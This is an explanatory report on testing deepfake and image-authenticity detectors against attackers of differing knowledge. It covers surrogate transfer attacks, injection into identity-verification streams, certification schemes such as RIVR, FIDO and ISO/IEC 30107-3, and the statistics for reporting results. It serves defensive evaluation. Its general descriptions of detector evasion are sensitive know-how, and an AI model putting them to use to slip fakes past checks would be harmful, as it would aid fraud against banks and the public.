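This average is useful for planning how many reviewers to hire, but it is misleading as a measure of security because the insider tier barely affects it. If the detector caught 90% of the insider's fakes instead of 2%, the average would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the insider's few fakes may be the ones someone worked hardest to get through, such as a forged picture released the day before an election.

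The shares can also change quickly. If somebody leaked the detector and 10% of fakes came from attackers with full access, replacing untouched fakes, average detection would drop to about 78% without any change to the detector. If a report gives each tier its own row, readers can redo this calculation with their own shares.

The intervals cover only the chance that the sample of fakes was unusually easy or hard, so they don't account for the possibility of a better attack in the same tier.

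A complete report would also show how the tool performs at different attack budgets. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives the AUC with a 95% interval and the share of fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate, and includes results for each budget in Eddoubi and colleagues' attacked images. It also reports that the average gap between the detector's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was between 0.03 and 0.09 on most ordinary collections, but reached 0.217 under the strongest attack. A reviewer who sees "80% likely to be fake" should therefore trust that number less when someone may have attacked the image.

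### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the evaluator tries one attack on 300 fakes that the detector had caught, and it never works. The true success rate may still be above zero. If the attack worked 1% of the time, the chance of 300 independent attempts all failing would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n attempts with no successes is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

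The attempts have to be independent. Three hundred versions of one picture might all fail because that picture is unusually easy to recognise, which would reveal little about other pictures. The 300 fakes should also resemble the ones the site expects to receive.

Even a 1% limit on the success rate may be too high. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who can keep trying new pictures has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 independent attempts. The limit also applies only to the attack the evaluator tried, so 300 failures with one method place no limit on the success rate of a different method.

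### A threat-model statement from 2026

In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe their attacker more fully than many developers of forensic detectors do. Their detector, DTS-Det, builds on the general-purpose image models DINOv3 and SigLIP2 and adds a component that examines how textures in different parts of an image relate. The detector receives only the image, without a watermark or manifest.

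In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants an AI-generated image to pass as real while keeping its quality and content. They don't know which detector the platform uses and can't see its parameters, training data or outputs, but they know the common designs and can train surrogate detectors. They may pass the image through a generator again, which keeps the scene but can rewrite the forensic traces, or they may add small changes developed using the surrogates. Wang and colleagues exclude white-box attacks and attacks optimised against DTS-Det itself, and they limit their claims to the attacks they tested.

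The paper is right to state these limits clearly, but its assumption that attackers never see the detector's results excludes many real uses. For example, a platform that labels AI-generated images shows every uploader the detector's result.

The tests also cover less than the threat model allows. For the surrogate attack, Wang and colleagues used images that Eddoubi and colleagues had already prepared on seven older detectors built on CLIP or convolutional networks. An attacker who knows the common designs could instead use a surrogate built on DINOv3 and SigLIP2, which Wang and colleagues had trained as a comparison. That attack could do much more damage, since transfer attacks tend to work best between similar detectors. Wang and colleagues call their tests "adaptive", although nobody had adapted the images from Eddoubi and colleagues to DTS-Det.

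One of the seven older detectors was a version of UnivFD, which Wang and colleagues also compare with DTS-Det. UnivFD's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 52.1% at 16 steps, but the changes had been prepared partly on UnivFD's design and not on DTS-Det's.

DTS-Det's accuracy was 94.1% on unaltered images from this collection, 88.1% at 8 steps, 78.4% at 16 and 81.6% at 32. The abstract gives 88.1% and the introduction 81.6%, but neither gives the lowest figure. An attacker allowed 32 steps can use only 16, so accuracy against that attacker is at most 78.4%. Accuracy may have risen at 32 steps because larger changes made the fakes easier to detect, as apparently happened in Mavali and colleagues' attack on HIVE.

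The abstract also calls these figures "detection rates", but they are accuracies on 1,000 attacked fakes and 1,000 real images. An accuracy of 78.4% could mean that DTS-Det flagged 56.8% of the fakes and none of the real images, or all of the fakes and 43.2% of the real images. The paper gives no threshold, false positive rate or confidence interval to show which is closer.

The test that passed images through a generator again used only one of the benchmark's 13 generators, an image-editing model called Bagel, and the detectors had trained on other images from it. Wang and colleagues compare the results with each detector's average accuracy on all 13 generators. The third column below adds the accuracy on unaltered images from Bagel alone, which they report elsewhere in the paper:

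| Detector | All 13 generators, no attack | Bagel, no attack | Bagel, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTS-Det | 99.6% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| AIDE | 87.3% | 82.7% | 49.9% |
| NPR | 79.7% | 59.6% | 50.2% |
| F3Net | 78.9% | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| FreqNet | 76.9% | 64.6% | 49.8% |

F3Net appears to lose almost 29 percentage points in the paper's comparison, but it was already close to guessing on Bagel images before the attack, which lowered its score by only about 5 points. The attack did less harm to most of DTS-Det's rivals than the comparison suggests. DTS-Det remains far ahead, so the paper's main finding still holds.

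### Common faults

Retuning the threshold after an attack can also produce a misleading result. Suppose the photo site's evaluator sees the detector catch only 450 fakes in the surrogate tier, lowers the threshold until it catches 850, and reports a detection rate of 85%. If the new threshold also flags 12% of genuine photographs, reviewers will have to check 6,000 of them a day instead of 500.

Evaluators also sometimes count an item as a successful attack when the tool had already misjudged it before the attack. In the casual tier of the worked example, the detector misses 190 of 1,000 fakes, but 100 of those needed no attack, so 19% overstates the attack success rate. The operator still needs the 19% figure because viewers will see all 190 fakes, so a report should give both the overall miss rate and the attack success rate, clearly labeled.

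Some papers use the same name for a different measure. Eddoubi and colleagues define attack success as the percentage fall in AUC because they had no calibrated threshold. By their definition, an attack that lowers a detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.45 has a success rate of 50%, although the detector then does slightly worse than chance.

Averaging over attacks is a serious fault when the attacker can pick the best one for each item. Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different third of the fakes. The average success rate is 33%, and so is the rate of the best single attack, but an attacker who can try all three will get every fake through. If s(a, x) is 1 when attack a succeeds on fake x and 0 otherwise, the evaluator should take the largest s(a, x) for each fake and then average over the N fakes:

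(1/N) Σₓ maxₐ s(a, x)

Li and colleagues' tests of web-derived editing tools show how much an attacker can gain from having more than one tool. Against the detector FakeVLM, each tool alone succeeded on fewer than half of the fakes. An attacker who could choose between two tools for each image, or use both, succeeded on 63.37% with the best pair. With the best set of four tools, the success rate was 92.08%.

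The per-item figure applies only if the attacker can find out which version worked, so the number of versions tried has to fit the tier's query budget. An attacker with no feedback would have to choose a single version without knowing whether it works.

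## Which attackers do benchmarks and certification schemes test?

Few buyers of authenticity tools can run a test like the photo site's, so most rely on public benchmarks, government trials and certificates. Each of these assumes a particular kind of attacker, often without describing it.

In the simplest tests, nobody tries to mislead the tool. The evaluator collects fakes and counts how many the tool catches. Other tests, such as the NTIRE 2026 contest, add ordinary processing. The images that Eddoubi and colleagues released go further, with changes prepared on surrogate detectors. Fewer tests include attackers who get feedback, but the simulated novice in WildFakeToolBench could see a detector's labels, and contestants in the NeurIPS 2024 contest received leaderboard scores. Attackers with full access appear mainly in research papers, where researchers attack detectors they have downloaded.

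One practical reason for this pattern is that a benchmark is usually a fixed collection of files, so it can't include an attack calculated from the parameters of a detector built later. To test attackers who can query a tool or have full access to it, an evaluator has to give someone working access to that tool and repeat the process for each new one.

ASVspoof 5, a 2024 contest for detectors of fake speech, shows that a fixed collection of recordings can test detectors against transfer attacks. Research teams contributed the fakes after testing them on surrogate detectors. For the first time in the series, the organisers also included adversarial attacks, such as filters designed to make a fake recording pass as genuine. A new detector that does well on these recordings has withstood transfer attacks, but none designed specifically against it.

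### White-box fakes and white-box attackers

A benchmark's labels can suggest a stronger attacker than the benchmark includes. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Le, Kim and colleagues (2024) evaluated 16 deepfake detectors in white-box, grey-box and black-box settings. These labels describe how much the evaluators know about how the fakes were made, not what an attacker knows about the detector.

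| Label | In this evaluation | In an attack on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The evaluators control the generation tool and the videos that go into it | The attacker has the detector's full design and parameters |
| Grey-box | The evaluators know part of how the fakes were made | The attacker knows some of the detector's components |
| Black-box | The evaluators know little or nothing about how the fakes were made | The attacker can submit media and see the output |

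For the white-box setting, Le and colleagues made their own dataset, which they describe as the first of its kind. A face swap puts one person's face into a video of another. If a detector catches one tool's swap but misses another tool's swap made from the same pair of videos, the difference must come from the tools. In fakes collected from the web, the people, lighting and compression also vary, so nobody can tell which factor made the detector fail.

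The white-box setting is therefore a controlled experiment and differs from a white-box attack, which is usually the hardest test a detector can face. A detector that catches every fake in the white-box setting could still miss every fake in a white-box attack.

The black-box setting is still relevant to attackers, because a forger who switches to a generator unfamiliar to the detector creates much the same problem as a fake of unknown origin. The forger needs no knowledge of the detector to do this.

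The choice of detectors also limits what a buyer can learn. Le and colleagues selected 51 detectors from 4,220 publications from 2019 to 2023. Only five targeted wholly synthetic images, and most of the others looked for swapped or re-animated faces. The team left out closed commercial products, such as Intel's FakeCatcher, because it couldn't examine how they worked.

### Showing a fake to the camera or injecting it

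The most detailed official tests come from biometrics. When someone opens a bank account online, the bank may ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software then checks that the document is genuine, that the person's face matches the one on the document, and that a live person is in front of the camera. The last check, called liveness detection, now tests for deepfakes as well as masks and printed photographs.

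An attacker can get a fake face into this process in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show something to the camera, such as a mask or a screen playing a deepfake. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed the fake into the data stream, so that the software treats it as a live recording.

When an attacker shows a fake on a screen, the camera may pick up reflections, the edge of the screen or the pattern of its pixels, and liveness software can look for these. An injected fake has none of these signs, so the software has to find traces of the generator or evidence that the data didn't come from a real camera. A product that stops every presentation attack may therefore do badly against injection.

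In Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium divides injection attacks by where they happen. The attacker can replace the camera feed, interfere with the app or device, or alter the data on its way to the remote service. He adds that vendors disagree about which of these points they are responsible for. Some regard data as outside their scope once their app has processed it, so if only the app is tested, neither the vendor nor the bank might check what happens to the data afterwards.

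A bank has one advantage over a social media platform because it controls the recording session. Stephanie Schuckers, who directs a biometrics research centre, described a check that displays shapes on the user's phone in a random order and looks for their reflections in the eye. To pass, an attacker's deepfake would have to reproduce the right reflections in real time. A photo-sharing site can't run such a check because it receives a finished file, so good results in biometric tests don't show that its detector will work well.

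Schuckers also said that most deepfakes in the datasets used to train these systems don't match the person they are supposed to imitate. At a bank, such a fake would fail the face comparison even if the liveness check missed it. To measure the danger from deepfakes, an evaluator should use ones that can pass both checks.

### The US government's identity tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products for all three checks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). In the 2025 round, it set a limit and a stricter goal for each error rate. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* reports the results for documents, where the limit was 10% and the goal was 1%. Seven systems judged photographs of genuine and fraudulent documents, taken with three smartphone models.

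Only one system stayed within all the limits, rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents and accepting 0.88% of fraudulent ones. The other six accepted between 5.68% and 76.68% of fraudulent documents under their worst test conditions. One of these rejected 97.3% of genuine documents and still accepted 10.28% of fraudulent ones, so it was both unusable and insecure.

DHS obtained the fraudulent documents with help from a laboratory at Homeland Security Investigations, its investigative branch. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes how the department built the collection and measured the error rates independently of the vendors. The attacker in this test is a counterfeiter who photographs a forged document and submits it without adapting it to the software. Much document fraud may work this way, but a counterfeiter who could try several versions on one product might succeed more often.

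The face comparison test included a stronger attacker than many biometric tests do. Evaluators often estimate the false match rate by comparing people at random, which assumes an impostor who makes no effort to resemble the victim. DHS also compared demographically similar people, which represents an impostor who has no technical skill but can choose a similar victim. For these pairs, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher than for random pairs, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate at an acceptable level.

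Liveness results varied even more. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six "active" systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 "passive" ones, which only analyse an image or video. Three active systems kept missed attacks within the limit, but only one passive system did. The passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Several passive systems missed at least 80% of attacks under their worst combination of phone and attack type, and one missed them all.

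Reporting the result for the worst combination of phone and type of fake is good practice, because an attacker can choose both. Vendors don't always do this in their announcements. DHS sorted its attacks into classes, and Aware said its passive system had blocked every attack in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's was the only passive system that stayed within the limit on missed attacks, so Aware's must have missed too many attacks from the other classes.

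The next round, RIVR-2, will add AI-generated documents and a separate test of deepfake detection, including impersonation on video calls. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) covers an October 2026 briefing on the round. The error rates DHS presented there came from the 2025 round, because DHS did not plan to accept systems for the deepfake test until December. DHS has so far kept vendors anonymous and intends to name them in RIVR-3.

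DHS also planned to ask outside organisations for deepfakes used in real attacks and details of how the attackers made them. This should make the test more realistic, but if DHS only replays those files, it will be testing attacks designed to beat other systems. As of September, DHS had not published a protocol, and it wasn't clear whether the test would include injection.

### The UK framework

Britain's Home Office and several partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, are building an evaluation framework for deepfake detectors of all kinds. According to the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (February 2026), the framework will test tools against impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images, and the results will set standards for industry.

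These categories distinguish deepfakes by the harm they do to people, but in all three the attacker usually wants the detector to miss a fake. The categories do suggest different capabilities. A fraudster who imitates a relative on a video call has to generate the fake in real time, while someone who posts a sexual image can spend days on it but has to keep the victim recognisable. The government's account names the harms but not what attackers may know, change or query, so it isn't yet clear whether the standards will cover deliberate evasion.

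A related contest, described in Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*, gives some idea of the methods. Sixteen teams faced five scenarios over four days at Microsoft's London office. They had to distinguish real, fake and partly manipulated recordings, and the organisers released a purpose-made dataset for each scenario at a different time. This tests how well people and tools cope with unfamiliar material under pressure, which matters to police. An attacker who adjusts a fake after seeing a detector's output would pose a different problem.

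### Attack potential

Certification schemes use a score called attack potential to compare attacks that have little in common, such as a silicone mask and an injected video. The score estimates how hard an attack is to carry out. The idea comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products. Its general evaluation manual gives points for five factors, and harder attacks get more points.

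The table scores a hypothetical attack in which someone injects a real-time face swap into a bank's identity check. One score is for the first person to develop the attack, and the other is for a customer who buys the finished software from them.

| Factor | Developer | Points | Customer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 | An afternoon | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | None | 0 |
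| Knowledge of the target | Documents that the vendor shares only with partners | 3 | Public information | 0 |
| Access | Easy, because anyone can open an account | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | | 1 |

In the Common Criteria's general scale, 14 to 19 points is "moderate" and below 10 is "basic". The fake and the bank's software are the same in both columns, but the attack's rating drops from moderate to basic because someone packaged it. Biometric schemes adapt the factors and points to their own field, and some score the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

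A high score means that few people could carry out the attack, not that it does more damage, as Somya Singh of the test laboratory BixeLab points out in Biometric Update's *BixeLab clarifies levels in biometrics testing, launches compliance platform*. An attack with a low score may do more harm overall, since thousands of people can use it. BixeLab also warns that levels mean different things in presentation and injection tests, and that evidence has to be recent. For example, testing for a certificate that covers only basic attacks would not have had to include the invented attack until the software went on sale.

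Adding the points together also loses information that an evaluator may need. On the general scale, sensitive knowledge of the product's design and up to two months of work each earn 7 points. A vendor could guard against the first by controlling access to its design documents, but that would not stop an outsider who can spend two months on the attack.

### What a certificate covers

Laboratories test liveness detection under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. It defines two error rates: the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine users and the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. The laboratory calculates the first rate separately for each type of fake, and the highest rate is the result at a given level of attack potential. The standard sets no pass mark, so the laboratory or certification scheme must set one.

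Biometric Update's *Vida passes BixeLab’s Level 3 biometric spoof detection test* reports that BixeLab made 125 presentation attacks on software from the Indonesian company Vida, using silicone masks, miniature heads and several kinds of deepfake shown on a screen. BixeLab reported a classification error rate of 0% for attacks, but it separately counted 38 attempts (30.4%) that ended in a timeout or no response.

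None of the 125 attempts succeeded, counting timeouts, which also keep the attacker out. But a timeout doesn't show that the software recognised the fake, and an attacker could try again. The software gave an answer on only 87 attempts. If these were independent, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at about 3.4%. The limit is higher for any one type of fake. If BixeLab had divided its attempts equally among five types, no successes in the 25 attempts with each type would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%.

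Vida's result doesn't cover injection attacks, which the company plans to test separately under CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification also known as CEN/TS 18099. The specification leaves out presentation attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers, and doesn't evaluate how well a device implements its cryptographic protections. Someone relying on a protected camera to sign its recordings would need other evidence that those protections are implemented well.

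ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* proposed an international standard so that laboratories could evaluate these defences in the same way. The first working draft followed in April 2025.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login and identity technology, sets pass marks. In 2021 it capped the share of attacks in which a system accepts an impostor as the victim at 15% for one certification level and 7% for another, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025). FIDO has since reorganised its levels, but the figures still give an idea of how much a certified product may let through. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker allowed five attempts would have a 30% chance of getting in. At 15% per attempt, the chance would be 56%. FIDO therefore also sets rules on the number of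 attempts.

FIDO has widened the range of attackers its requirements cover, adding deepfake video in 2023. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) has a section on injection attacks, but it applies only to products that verify identity from a face, not to components such as a fingerprint reader. Schuckers said that the face verification requirements, now at version 5.0, require more test subjects at Level 2 and lower rates of false acceptance and false rejection, to match US government guidelines. False acceptance here normally means mistaking one ordinary person for another, so these changes concern accuracy when nobody is using a fake, and buyers shouldn't read them as stricter limits on deepfakes.

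### What the law requires

Regulators have begun to make some of these tests compulsory. Biometric Update's *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow* reports that companies providing "qualified" trust services in Europe, such as legally recognised electronic signatures, need proof of testing against presentation and injection attacks by the end of 2026. The requirement comes from a technical standard, ETSI TS 119 461.

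The US guidelines for remote identity checks that NIST finalised in July 2025 also cover both forged media and injection. Providers must use technical controls that increase confidence that media came from a genuine sensor, and must analyse the media for signs of forgery. According to Biometric Update, they must also test automated detectors on available genuine and manipulated media to measure how often the detectors flag genuine media and how often they miss manipulated media. A provider could apparently meet this testing requirement with existing deepfakes that nobody had altered to evade its detector.

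Laws on labelling AI-generated content are vaguer about attackers. Young and colleagues noted in January 2026 that new laws would require widespread use of provenance and watermarking methods, but regulators were still defining the details. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires AI providers to mark synthetic content with methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". A voluntary code of practice is meant to help providers comply.

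The Act doesn't specify whether "robust" covers deliberate attacks or only ordinary processing. It is also unclear what "technically feasible" requires, since Zhang and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee against removal. A regulator can sensibly ask for a watermark that is hard to remove, but only after deciding what resources to assume the attacker has.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. This implies an attacker who wants to remove the disclosure, but the law doesn't specify what that attacker knows or can do. A disclosure could meet this requirement and still be easy to forge onto a genuine photograph.

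The same law requires providers to offer the public a free tool that detects their disclosures, so they also face attackers who can query it. The law lets providers place reasonable limits on access to protect the security of their systems, so an evaluator testing compliance should set the query budget to match the tool's actual limits.

### Where the tests leave gaps

The table places each test under the goal it mainly measures. A blank cell means that none of these tests covers the combination.

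| Attacker's knowledge and capability | Pass a fake as genuine | Make genuine media look fake | Credit the wrong source | Make the origin unknowable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge; submits an ordinary fake | Le and colleagues; UK contest; RIVR documents | | | |
| No knowledge; ordinary processing | NTIRE 2026 | | | Google's tests of SynthID |
| Shows a fake to the camera | RIVR liveness; ISO/IEC 30107-3; FIDO Alliance | | | |
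| Injects a fake into the data stream | CEN | | | |
| Has surrogate detectors; changes pixels or sound | Eddoubi and colleagues; ASVspoof 5 | Eddoubi and colleagues | | |
| Gets feedback; edits the image | WildFakeToolBench | | | NeurIPS 2024 contest |
| Has the tool's full parameters | | | | |

None of the tests measures whether an attacker could disable the service, learn its secrets or make it credit the wrong source. C2PA's assurance levels are relevant to the last of these because they concern how well a product protects its signing process, but applicants earn them by submitting documents, not by withstanding an attack.

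Researchers have run some of the tests in the bottom row on detectors they could download. For a closed product, the vendor has to run these tests itself or give the product's parameters to someone else who will. A buyer can ask the vendor for the result, the perturbation budget and the name of whoever designed the attack.

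## Should evaluators assume the strongest attacker or the likeliest one?

The benchmarks and certification schemes in the previous section all leave out an attacker who has the tool's full parameters. Some security researchers consider this the most important attacker to test. Others think this danger hardly exists, because real attackers get what they want by easier means. The choice of attacker affects which tools people buy, since a detector that does well against one kind may do badly against another.

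### The case for the strongest attacker

Kerckhoffs advised designers not to depend on secrets, because secrets leak. If evaluators assume that outsiders don't have a detector's parameters, their result stops applying once someone publishes the parameters. The result may mean little even before then, because attackers with well-chosen surrogate detectors can do almost as much damage as attackers with full access.

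A worst-case result also covers weaker attackers. Under the same perturbation budget, an insider can do anything an outsider can, so if the insider's best attack succeeds on 20% of fakes, no outsider can do better than 20%. This limit holds even if outsiders improve their methods or buy faster computers. Evaluators have to update a result against today's typical attacker whenever typical attackers improve.

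Testers rarely know whether they have found the insider's best attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports attacks that circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that three such papers showed to be weaker than originally reported. A white-box attack that works is therefore lasting evidence of a weakness, but if it fails, the testers may simply have missed a better one.

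### The case for the likeliest attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defending classifiers against altered inputs are about "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. One of their examples is research on subtly altering stop signs so that self-driving cars misread them. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, a propagandist can post a real photograph of an old explosion with a false caption, and a detector of AI-generated images will correctly classify it as real.

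They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered items until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made more mistakes on ordinary items than an undefended classifier, which made those defences more vulnerable to this attack. Carlini and Farid's forger, who needs only one generated portrait to get through, could attack a social media site this way.

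The usual white-box test of a forensic detector gives attackers the detector's parameters, which few of them have, but doesn't let them crop the picture or switch to another generator, which anyone can do.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. They then examined about 9,000 phishing webpages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been uncertain about. Most looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

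Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers pick the method that works for the least money and effort, so a defence is useful if it makes attacks take more of either, even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. But researchers seldom measure money and effort well. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The number of queries is a poor substitute. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first.

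This evidence comes from phishing and may not apply fully to authenticity tools. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, because attackers don't have the parameters and can't query the system. But anyone can query a public media checker, and many forensic detectors are free to download. Attackers also don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests they could try random changes and keep the best one, though this is less efficient.

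A better argument against relying on worst-case scores is that they can hide real differences between tools. When attackers had full access to Eddoubi and colleagues' seven detectors, the AUCs fell almost to zero, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer one detector over another. The detectors that the attackers had no access to still differed widely.

### How common do attacks have to be?

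Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagreed with part of it and gave his own view in a separate section. He argued that the number of possible errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. He also thought it was usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always or never present.

An evaluator can calculate how common attacks must be before a more resistant detector becomes the better choice. Suppose detector A catches 95% of ordinary fakes and 5% of attacked ones, while detector B catches 90% and 45%, with the same false positive rate. B loses 5 percentage points on ordinary fakes and gains 40 on attacked ones. It catches more fakes overall if the attacked share is above

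5 / (5 + 40) ≈ 11%.

Goodfellow cites a similar comparison in which one defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

This calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful. If one attacked fake does as much damage as ten ordinary ones, B becomes the better choice once attacked fakes make up just over 1% of the total. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often people attack these tools and how much harm successful attacks do.

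### What attackers have been caught doing

The largest body of evidence comes from identity fraud. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, analysed about 27 million selfies from early 2026 that had failed its checks for reasons related to fraud:

| How the selfie reached the software | No AI content | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
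| Injected into the data stream | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

Most of these attackers used the simpler method of showing something to the camera. Even those who injected a selfie usually chose a video of a real person, perhaps to avoid checks for AI content. Persona had earlier shared reports of online marketplaces that sold personal details, documents and a selfie video together for $12. At that price, making a good deepfake may not be worth the effort.

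Some attackers do adapt to forensic detectors. According to Persona, the most sophisticated ones often suppress the telltale traces in AI selfies or add noise to avoid detection. The company gives no figure for how common this is.

A later Persona study covered more than seven million selfie checks at 50 organisations that faced many injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Persona links missing camera metadata to higher selfie verification failure rates* reports that one method looked for suspicious camera names, and that five names accounted for about 60% of the submissions it flagged. Many of these submitters apparently hadn't disguised their software, but the figure would not include those who had.

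The evidence from journalism looks quite different. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious media from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a clip of air strikes in Tehran that turned out to be a recording of a monitor playing security-camera footage. In another case, the detectors couldn't reach a conclusion about a video of a Russian politician because its resolution was too low. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) adds a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, whose format was missing from the tools' training data, and a recording in Khmer, which some tools didn't support.

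Neither article describes a file tailored to a particular detector. A forger might re-record a clip to hide traces of the forgery, but people also film screens just to share what they see, and a specialist who receives the copy often can't tell which happened. WITNESS (2025) notes that detectors do well on videos with clear speech and no background noise, but that such videos are the exception. A tool that fails on ordinary degraded files won't help these users, whether or not anyone attacks it.

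Incident databases provide less evidence about attacks on authenticity tools. *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, many aimed at defrauding people. A scam video can succeed without anyone running it through a detector, so these incidents are evidence that deepfakes are common, but not that people often attack authenticity tools.

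### What the record leaves out

Persona counted only failed attempts, which can make skilled attackers look much less important than they are. Suppose a company receives 9,900 crude attempts, of which 1% succeed, and 100 skilled ones, of which 60% succeed. Skilled attackers then account for 0.4% of the recorded failures (40 of 9,841) but 38% of the successes (60 of 159).

A fraud case in Spain shows how easily a successful method could go unnoticed. According to OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), police arrested someone accused of using a live face swap to get electronic signature certificates under more than 30 identities, in 38 attempts. The case might not have been recorded if a brief malfunction had not exposed the suspect's real face. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*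 adds that the suspect injected the video and used special lighting to imitate the security features of identity documents.

The WITNESS cases have a similar gap, because they include only media that somebody found suspicious enough to send in. Victims also miss some fakes. Biometric Update cites a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 had noticed a deepfake or other AI, though the true figure may be higher, according to the survey.

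The reports are also hard to combine because many use the term "deepfake" without explaining which check failed. Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have proposed a common vocabulary for selfie fraud that may make future reports easier to compare (Singal, 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'*).

The evidence suggests that most attacks are crude, but it does not show that skilled attacks are rare among those that succeed, or that they do little harm. Apruzzese and colleagues are also cautious in their presentation, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

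### How long will skill be a barrier?

AI agents can now write, run and correct code, so an attacker no longer needs to be a good programmer. Most attacks are crude. If that is because attackers lack the skill for anything better, agents could change attackers' behaviour quickly, but if crude attacks work well enough, attackers have little reason to switch until defences improve.

Some evidence suggests the skill barrier is already falling. The simulated novice in WildFakeToolBench needed only a small model from 2024 to turn public advice into working tools, and today's agents are far more capable. Persona says fraudsters are using AI to overcome some of the technical difficulties of injection attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate the design of adaptive attacks. Vendors shouldn't rely on that conclusion now, because agents can now read about a defence,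 write an attack and revise it after a failure.

Other evidence suggests that attackers' behaviour changes more slowly than their abilities. Capable AI tools were widely available in early 2026, yet 76.5% of the fraudulent selfies in Persona's data contained no AI content. Persona also describes fraud rings that use bots or AI to make hundreds of thousands of poor attempts, hoping that one gets through. AI makes crude attacks easier too, which may delay the switch to better ones.

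An agent can write an attack, but it can't supply a closed detector's parameters or raise a query limit. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that attacks on image classifiers work less well against real cloud services than in research papers, some of which report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. This is only partly reassuring for authenticity tools, since Eddoubi and colleagues defeated the commercial detector Sightengine using only surrogate models.

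The invented face-swap attack on a bank in the previous section had an attack potential score of 18 points for its developer, including 6 for expertise and 4 for three weeks of work. If an agent supplied the expertise and finished the work in an afternoon, the score would drop to 8 and the rating would fall from "moderate" to "basic". The remaining points are for restricted documents, access to the bank's service and specialised equipment, none of which the agent would provide.

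Direct evidence is still thin. Persona gives no figures for how much AI helps with injection, and the simulated novice worked only in a laboratory. Until there is more evidence, evaluators should be wary of treating programming skill as a limit on attackers, especially for a tool that people will use for years. They could give a current AI agent the casual attacker's access and query budget, have it attack the tool, and report the model, the date and the cost. Limits on access and queries are safer assumptions, provided the operator enforces them.

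### Reporting results by tier

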